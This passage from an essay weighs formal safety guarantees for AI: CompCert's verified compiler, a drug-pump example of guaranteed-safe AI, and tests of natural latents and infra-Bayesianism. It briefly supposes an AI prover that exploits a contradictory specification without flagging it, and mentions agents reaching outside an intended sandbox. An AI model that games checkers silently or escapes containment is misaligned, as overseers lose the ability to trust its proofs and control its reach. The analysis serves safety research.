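CompCert was one of these compilers, but it came with a computer-checked proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the original program. Yang and colleagues found six wrong translations that came from a part of CompCert the proof didn't cover. In one, CompCert compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1, and wrongly treated −1 as larger.

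Two more bugs came from the specification, CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler therefore produced an instruction containing −44,432, although the 16 bits available can't hold anything below −32,768. The proof was correct, but only for the processor as the specification described it. Fortunately, the next program in the chain rejected the instruction.

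Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler they tested, but they found no wrong translations in that part of CompCert after six years of processor time. Regehr, one of the team, later tested two newer versions on a million random programs each and again found no wrong translations. This refutes the prediction that nobody would ever verify a program large enough to be useful.

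CompCert's developers had several advantages that most people writing specifications lack. Other people had already spent years defining C, and processor manufacturers publish descriptions of their instructions. These definitions change slowly, so a proof stays useful for a long time. Most importantly, a compiler only has to preserve a program's meaning, so its specification doesn't have to cover what the program is for. If a payroll program underpays everyone, a correct compiler will produce machine code that underpays them by the same amount.

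Even this specification doesn't require CompCert to translate every valid program. Random testing also made CompCert stop with an internal error on some valid programs. These failures don't contradict the theorem, because it covers only the translations that CompCert completes, and even a compiler that never translated anything would satisfy it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to give AI systems similar guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches to doing so. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three things. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave, a *safety specification* states what must or must not happen, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or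 an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

Suppose a neural network controls a pump that gives a patient a dose of painkiller every hour. Nobody understands the network well enough to predict its choices, so the engineers add a simple device that cuts any dose above 10 mg down to 10 mg. Let x be the amount of drug in the patient's body just after one dose, c the fraction that the body clears in an hour, and u the next dose. Just after that dose, the amount is

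(1 − c)x + u.

The world model is that c is always at least 0.25. The specification is that the amount never exceeds 40 mg. The verifier can use Floyd's method. If the patient has at most 40 mg now, at most 30 mg will be left in an hour, and a dose of at most 10 mg brings the total to no more than 40. A patient who starts with none of the drug will therefore never go above the limit, whatever the network does.

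This is a real guarantee, and it doesn't require looking inside the network. Suppose, though, that a patient with damaged kidneys clears only 10 percent of the drug an hour. If the network keeps requesting the full dose, the amount passes 40 mg at the fifth dose and climbs towards 100 mg. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model is wrong about this patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this problem. They want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where possible. The engineers could follow this advice by assuming a slower clearance, but that assumption would have drawbacks.

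| Slowest clearance allowed for, per hour | Largest dose that keeps everyone below the limit | Most that a patient who clears 25 percent can build up to |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 mg | 40 mg |
| 10% | 4 mg | 16 mg |
| 5% | 2 mg | 8 mg |

If patients need about 20 mg to relieve their pain, a pump that is safe for people with damaged kidneys will leave the ordinary patient in pain. The engineers could instead keep the 10 mg limit and accept a probabilistic guarantee. If one patient in a thousand clears less than 25 percent an hour, a patient chosen at random has at most a 0.1 percent chance of going over 40 mg. The 0.1 percent figure depends on the accuracy of the study that measured how fast patients clear the drug.

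The specification can be wrong too. Forty milligrams might be safe for most adults but dangerous for a small child or someone who has taken sleeping pills, and only medical evidence can settle that. A pump that never gives any drug also meets the specification. The engineers could add a minimum dose, but the dose is a stand-in for what people want, which is for the patient to be comfortable and keep breathing.

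Fetzer's objection applies too, since a valve can stick open or a nurse can give an extra dose by hand. The usual reply is that engineers can measure how often valves stick and include that in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model doesn't have to be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and how people will use the system. The pump's model can leave out the weather, for instance.

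This is a good reply for a pump, which affects the patient only through the drug it delivers. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose agent that writes code and sends emails, because the harm an email does depends on who reads it and what they do next. Nobody knows what number would correspond to the 25 percent. If we cautiously assume that readers might do anything, we can't prove that any email is safe, so the agent will never be allowed to send one.

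One way to avoid this problem is to limit what the agent can affect, for example by running it on a computer with no internet connection. But then the world model includes the assumption that there is no connection. That assumption was false in the security tests that Anthropic reported in September 2026, because of a configuration mistake. A proof that the models couldn't reach outside systems would have applied only to the configuration the testers thought they had.

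In late 2026, developers still judge their most capable AI models mainly by testing them. Formal guarantees are more common for ordinary software, but even there, readers must check carefully what has been proved. SP1 Hypercube runs programs and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran them correctly. In October 2025, its makers announced a joint project to verify all of its core components in Lean. Gunton (2026) later explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the system could still have a bug because the project had established strong security properties only for certain parts of it.

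### When proofs became cheap

De Millo and colleagues thought that a programmer's screen would never show the message "VERIFIED". In 2026, AI systems began to prove major mathematical results in a form that computers can check. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that an AI-generated proof had settled how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers must grow with their size, and that Lean had checked the exponent. In December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, and a formal version of its proof also passed computer checkers.

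A reader who trusts the checker can skip the argument in such a proof and read only the definitions and the final statement. In pure mathematics these are often short, and mathematicians have used the same definitions for generations, so they would probably notice if a statement didn't mean what was intended. A new definition of "safe" has no such history. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but it still takes a lot of work to find out whether a definition fits a hospital patient or an AI agent.

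When proofs are easy to produce, bad specifications can even become more dangerous. Suppose someone adds to the pump's world model the assumption that no patient clears more than 20 percent of the drug an hour, forgetting that the model already assumes every patient clears at least 25 percent. These assumptions contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a checker will now accept a proof that the pump is safe with doses of 1,000 mg. A person writing the proof by hand might wonder why it was so easy, but an AI system whose only task is to satisfy the checker has no reason to point this out.

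Independence also matters more now. If one AI system writes a program, its specification and the proof that the two match, a misunderstanding of what people wanted can affect all three, and the proof checker will not detect it.

Mathematicians have a different worry. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but says that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is mathematicians' real goal.

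*A Polemical Overreach* (Lipton, 2019) had made a similar point, looking back at the 1979 paper. Thomas Hales proved a conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, then produced a formal proof to remove any doubt. Maryna Viazovska solved the same problem in eight dimensions with a proof that several people understood within days. Within a week, she and four others had adapted it to 24 dimensions. Lipton thought a proof like Viazovska's was worth more because it helped people prove something new.

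A hospital mostly needs the theorem about its pump to be true, whether or not it leads to new mathematics. But understanding the proof helps too. Anyone who has followed the argument from 40 mg to 30 and back to 40 can see that it depends on the 25 percent drop, and will think of patients with bad kidneys, while seeing only the word "VERIFIED" gives no particular reason to ask about them.

### The specification test

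Lipton also asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Nobody can prove this, because what people want isn't a formal statement, but there can be good or bad evidence that a specification captures it. The specification test is to ask what evidence there is that the proved statement captures the property people wanted.

It helps to check first that a specification rejects a system everyone knows is bad. The pump that gives no drug and the compiler that translates nothing both satisfy their specifications, so each specification needs another requirement. Yao's definition of a safe network does worse. It requires only a wide safety margin, so it accepts a fire alarm wired backwards, which rings except when there is a fire, because reversing the wiring doesn't change the margin. We should also test a system everyone knows is good, since we may notice a contradictory world model or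 an impossible standard only when no real system can satisfy the specification.

A second specification, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, is another source of evidence. If the two disagree about some case, at least one is wrong. Testing the finished system helps for the same reason. Tests with randomly generated programs exposed the gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC. CompCert's proof could not have exposed it, because the proof assumed the description was correct.

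A reader of Lipton's essay objected that the question matters less than it seems. He wrote that software engineers now use formal methods mainly to find more bugs at a lower cost, and that a specification can help with that without being perfect. This is true, and it is a good reason to write partial specifications, but it doesn't justify proving that a system meets a partial specification and then advertising the system as safe. The hospital can rely on the proof that its patients will stay below 40 mg, and leave the nurses to check whether they are still in pain, provided that the pump's maker promises only the 40 mg limit on the label.

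## Two current alignment theories put to the tests

Catastrophe theory and cybernetics are easier to judge because we know how they turned out, but people who fund or rely on alignment research have to judge unfinished theories. Natural latents and infra-Bayesianism are two active programmes in the theory of agents. Both have real theorems but little contact so far with working AI systems. Natural latents concern whether an AI system and a person can share concepts, and infra-Bayesianism concerns how an agent should act in a world too complicated for it to describe.

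### Natural latents

Two people can predict the same events equally well and still think about them in different terms. If an AI system thinks in terms that have no human equivalent, we may be unable to tell it what we want or to understand what it plans. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks for conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts.

The theory of natural latents represents a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A latent variable *mediates* between two observations, X1 and X2, if X1 gives no further information about X2 once we know the variable's value. It is *redundant* if we can work out its value from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas comes close, because a thermometer gives the same reading in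 any part of the gas, and once we know the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one part tells us almost nothing about a distant part.

For a simpler example, suppose we flip a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and we initially consider every bias (chance of heads) equally likely. If the first batch contains 700 heads, we expect about 700 in the second. But someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias mediates between the batches exactly. It is also approximately redundant, since either batch alone is usually enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points.

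The exact bias has infinitely many decimal places, which no number of flips could reveal, so we have to round it before we can measure how redundant it is. We can divide the scale from 0 to 1 into tenths and note which tenth contains the first batch's share of heads. The second batch's share falls in the same tenth about 86 percent of the time. On average, someone who saw only the second batch would have 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's tenth, compared with 3.3 bits for someone who saw neither. However, the rounded bias no longer mediates perfectly, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and about 1 bit of this remains once we know the tenth. Narrower intervals would reduce this error but increase the uncertainty about which interval contains the first batch's share.

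The main theorem connects two latent variables. Let M be a mediator with error ε_med, the information that X1 and X2 still share once we know M. Let R be a redundant variable with error ε_red, the most uncertainty about R that remains after seeing either observation. Then the uncertainty about R that remains once we know M is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

If both errors are zero, M determines R completely. This is because X1 and X2 both reveal R, so R is part of what they share, and M accounts for everything they share.

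Wentworth and Lorell test this on the coin, taking M to be its bias and R to be the first batch's majority, heads or tails. The two batches have different majorities about 2 percent of the time, and ε_red is 0.058 bits. The bias mediates exactly, so by the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, well below the bound.

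Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and that each uses a latent variable that mediates between X1 and X2. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, then any such variable Bob uses must determine it. For example, Bob might never think about the chance of heads and only consider how the metal is distributed in the coin. If that distribution explains everything the batches have in common, it also determines the coin's bias.

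Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the entire first batch or the entire second batch as his "concept", because either one trivially accounts for everything the two batches share. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if her latent can be determined from each batch alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

### The 2023 critique and what has changed

Wentworth had been working on these ideas for several years before the 2025 paper. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the earlier work in *Natural Abstractions*. They thought the subject was important but the theory was much less complete than Wentworth's optimistic descriptions suggested.

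One of their objections is that the theory accounts for information but not computation. A one-way function scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent is a scrambled copy of Alice's, it determines hers, but nobody could actually translate one into the other.

Another is that the results depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles have positions s + d and s − d, where s is 10 or −10, d is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally likely. We can work out either position from the other. If the first particle is at 11, for example, s must be 10 and d must be 1, so the second is at 9. Both bits of information are therefore redundant. But physicists also describe pairs of particles by their midpoint and separation, which here are given by s and d. Knowing one of these tells us nothing about the other, so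 in this description nothing is redundant.

Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, so there is a natural way to divide the world into regions. He added that how we describe each region internally doesn't affect the result. The critics weren't convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass also seems reasonable. Wentworth's reply works well for gases and gears, but it is less clear what the regions would be for a concept such as consent.

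Chan, Lang and Jenner also complained that the theorems described infinite limits. One theorem concerned the information that survives at an infinite distance, but a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away even though it doesn't matter to anyone in another galaxy. They found no theorem showing that different minds learn the same concepts. Wentworth considers this mainly an empirical question, and the three were worried that he had said three times in 2021 that he expected to run experiments soon, yet no major ones had appeared by 2023.

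The 2025 paper addresses the complaint about limits, since its theorems cover two finite observations and include the errors. It also has full proofs where some of the earlier work had only sketches. But it still assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up what they observe, and still does not cover how hard the translation is to compute. It gives only an intuitive argument that a system with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents.

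The programme has also had trouble with a proof about a weaker kind of redundancy, which requires only that the second observation add little information about the latent once we know the first. (For the exact bias of our coin, the second batch adds about half a bit.) In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that whenever a latent satisfies the weaker definition, another satisfies the stronger one, with a total error at most a constant multiple of the first latent's. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report finding a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours of work. They still believed the claim, because the largest ratio of the second error to the first that they found in their numerical searches was about 1.82.

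In August 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof, after about a month of work with AI systems. Another researcher had independently written a formal statement of the claim, and the proof could be adapted to that statement, which is good evidence that it proves what people meant. But the proof's multiplier was 1,771. Others have since reduced it to 96, which is still too large for most purposes. With a multiplier of 96, if the weaker version holds with a total error of a tenth of a bit, the stronger version could have an error of almost 10 bits.

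A different weakness, which is harder to repair, appears when the two agents' predictions are only nearly the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an essay from within the programme, gives an example in which a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2^50, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, but Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Both latents have errors of only about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

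Some readers thought this was as it should be, since one clever experiment can change how scientists think about a whole subject. That seems right, but it means that a person and an AI system can nearly agree without sharing concepts. The essay also proves a weaker bound for latents built in a particular way, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

### Evidence from trained networks

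Experiments on neural networks provide some support for the general idea of shared concepts. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how consistently features recur across 162 trained networks. The networks' features scored 0.196 on average, compared with 0.031 for features taken directly from the pixels, so the networks share more than the images alone would explain.

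Other results are mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite an experiment in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) concludes from more recent work that networks trained for similar tasks sometimes converge on similar representations, but that the extent is unclear. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that the usual training method makes any two deep linear networks of a certain kind learn the same representation, up to a rotation. They also find at least six ways this convergence can fail.

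These studies don't measure mediation or redundancy, so even the favourable ones don't show that networks converge on natural latents in particular. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which presented the flawed proof, suggests looking for natural latents in data by finding three variables that each mediate between the other two. The flaw doesn't affect this suggestion.

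| Test | Natural latents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Pass | Common sense doesn't suggest that Bob's concept must determine Alice's, or how large the error can be |
| Transfer | Pass | The proof uses facts about entropy that hold for any probabilities, and needs no channel or code |
| Neutral-name | Pass | If we call the latent N, any variable that explains what X1 and X2 share still determines N |
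| Exclusion | No answer yet | "AI systems learn natural latents" rules out little until someone fixes the variables and the permitted error |
| Assumptions | Fail | People and AI systems don't make identical predictions, and a small difference can change the latents completely |
| Measurement | No answer yet | We can calculate the errors for a coin, but the studies of trained networks measured other things |
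| Specification | Fail | People want a translation they can use, and the theorem also accepts a hopelessly scrambled one |

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing infra-Bayesianism since 2020 to fix a weakness in Bayesian learning. The strongest guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn to act well assume that its list of possible worlds includes the real one, or something very close to it. No real agent can have such a list, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents just as complicated, some of which may be trying to predict its actions.

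An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, without any weights for how likely each one is. The agent scores each policy by its average reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

Suppose we know that an urn holds 100 balls, at least 40 of them red and at least 30 blue. The other 30 could be either colour, so the chance of drawing red is between 0.4 and 0.7. We win a prize if we correctly name the colour of the next ball drawn.

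| Policy | Chance of winning with 40 red balls | Chance of winning with 70 red balls | Guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Bet on blue | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin gives the best guarantee. If we weighted it towards red, we would win less than 50 percent of the time with 40 red balls, and if we weighted it towards blue, the same would happen with 70. A Bayesian who thought every number of red balls from 40 to 70 equally likely would bet on red and expect to win 55 percent of the time. The infra-Bayesian gives up those extra 5 percentage points to avoid the risk of winning only 40 percent of the time.

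The guarantee depends on the balls being in the urn before the toss. If an opponent could see the coin land and then choose the 30 unknown balls, we would win 40 percent of our bets on red and 30 percent of our bets on blue. The coin would then guarantee only 35 percent, and always betting on red would be better.

Worst-case thinking can also make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose a different urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. We win if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, someone tells us so, and we win if we correctly guess whether it is red or black. Planning to guess "black" wins with any of the 60 black and yellow balls, which guarantees a two-thirds chance of winning. Planning to guess "red" guarantees only a one-third chance, because there may be no yellow balls.

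Now we learn that the ball isn't yellow. If we apply the worst-case rule afresh, we switch to "red", the worse plan, because "red" will be right at least a third of the time, while there may be no black balls at all. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by also counting what we would have won in the cases that didn't happen. If there are k black balls, there are 60 − k yellow ones. "Black" therefore has k + (60 − k) = 60 winning balls, whatever k is, while "red" has 30 + (60 − k), which could be as low as 30, so we stick with "black".

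### Regret bounds and the first working agent

Researchers measure how well such an agent learns by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with some standard. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies an agent that chooses repeatedly among several actions and has to learn which set of distributions goes with each. The standard is the best reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets from the start. In the first urn, this would be 0.5 per draw. The paper proves a general upper bound on the regret of an algorithm called IUCB, and another for cases where the best action beats the others by a definite margin. It also proves lower bounds for some special cases. An upper bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is especially useful, because the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

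*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent chooses between two slot machines. The first machine's chance of paying out is between 0.3 and 0.7, the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8, and both can change every round. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout. Its chance is then at most 0.3 below that of the better choice in any round, whereas an agent that always played the first machine could be 0.5 below. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of one extreme pair of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with an evenly spread belief would also have chosen the second machine.

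In another experiment, one machine pays out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but in "risky" worlds the agent sometimes loses 1,000 on the better machine. When 99 percent of worlds were risky and a Bayesian agent believed that only 1 percent were, it suffered this loss in 65 percent of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent suffered it in 4 percent, and a Bayesian agent with the correct belief did equally well. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent.

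The reported losses imply that in risky worlds, each play of the dangerous machine had a 1 percent chance of disaster, for an average loss of 10 per play. Disasters aside, that machine yielded 0.4 more per play than the other. So a Bayesian agent that knew which machine was which would avoid the dangerous one if it gave risky worlds a probability above 0.4/10, or 4 percent. The worst-case rule protected the agent against a badly mistaken belief, but a little doubt about that belief would also have protected it.

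The agent also did well on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a visible $1 behind. When the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, taking only the closed box is the most profitable policy, and the agent followed it. But Aryal and colleagues had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had none of the uncertainty the theory is about. It succeeded because it compared whole policies instead of single actions, and the worst-case rule contributed nothing.

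These are small problems with a few possible outcomes, and each round starts fresh. Real AI agents can delete files or send emails that affect everything they do afterwards. Aryal and colleagues say larger problems remain open, and that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Test | Infra-Bayesianism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Pass | "Prepare for the worst" suggests betting on red, but the calculation shows that a coin guarantees more |
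| Transfer | Pass | When each set contains one distribution, the theory reduces to Bayes' rule, and the two kinds of agent then behaved identically in a test |
| Neutral-name | Pass | If we call the set K, the agent still gets at least the worst average reward in K, provided that the truth is in K |
| Exclusion | Pass | If we kept replacing the ball and drew red 90 percent of the time in the long run, the range from 0.4 to 0.7 would be wrong |
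| Assumptions | No answer yet | For a working AI agent, we would need a set that contains the truth but is narrow enough to be useful |
| Measurement | No answer yet | We can count balls to find the urn's limits, but we have no agreed way to find them for the open world |
| Specification | Fail | The guarantee covers whatever reward the designers chose, even time spent on a platform |

### How patient should we be?

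Most of the passes in the two tables concern the mathematics, and most of the failures and missing answers concern its connection to real AI systems. A supporter could say that this pattern is normal for a young theory, and that the same tests would have ruled out some very good theories.

Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543. It implied that the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift but couldn't find it, because the stars were much farther away than most people had imagined. Its absence seemed to contradict the theory, and nobody measured the shift convincingly until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. Singular learning theory also existed for many years before anyone could estimate its central quantity in a large network.

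Alignment researchers have a further reason to ask for patience. *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* compares their task to curing a disease that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can collect data or test drugs. The comparison is weaker now that researchers have capable AI agents to experiment on, but these may still differ from the systems that worry people most.

ARIA, a British government research agency, argues that advanced AI systems may anticipate and exploit situations beyond human experience, so testing won't be reliable enough to certify them. It considers mathematical proof a neglected alternative. Theorems can come before the technology they apply to. Turing published his result about halting in 1936, years before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

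There may be little time left for such research to help, though. In *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, David Manheim (2023) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, once its best-known advocate, had come to think it could no longer make much difference before powerful AI arrived. Manheim calls this conclusion premature at best and argues that foundational work also helps people who study present-day systems.

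Failing a test is a reason not to rely on a claim yet, but research on it can continue, so the objection about Copernicus isn't decisive. A company shouldn't justify releasing an AI system by citing a theorem about natural latents that supposedly shows the system shares our concepts, but a funder could still reasonably pay for another year of work on the theorem. Copernicus is also a selective example, because we remember him for being right. People have been patient with many theories that came to nothing, and these would have seemed just as promising to their supporters.

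A funder therefore needs evidence of progress that a young theory can realistically provide. A worked example with a known answer is the least we should expect, and both programmes have one. We can also ask whether a theory is precise enough for people to find its mistakes. Natural latents do better here than a vague claim that intelligent minds think alike, because Harwood and Gillen could show exactly which step of the proof failed, and the noisy channel example shows which assumption is fragile.

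Next we can ask for a small experiment that could have contradicted the theory. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) uses a very simplified model of a neural network to predict, among other things, that deeper networks learn more abstract representations. Its experiments tested these predictions on small image-recognition networks that clearly violated the model's assumptions, and the results still agreed in direction, though not in exact numbers. This is a good reason to try a larger network next, though it doesn't show that the theory works for a frontier model.

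To test natural latents in a similar way, researchers could train two differently built networks to predict the second batch of coin flips from the first, then check whether a simple calculation can translate one network's estimate of the bias into the other's. If both networks predicted well but no simple translation worked, the objection about computation would look much more serious. For infra-Bayesianism, a fair next test would be a task with irreversible mistakes, in which the agent's sets come from data and its Bayesian opponent has a broad belief instead of a badly wrong one.

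These requests resemble the conditions that the US Navy's reviewers set for catastrophe theorists in 1983, which also required the theorists to say what they would measure and how. Agreeing on a date helps too, since Chan, Lang and Jenner could point to experiments that for two years had been expected soon. Funders can also ask for proofs earlier than they used to. Lorell, working with AI systems, took about a month to replace a proof that had been broken for a year, so a theory's supporters now have less reason to leave their central claims as sketches.
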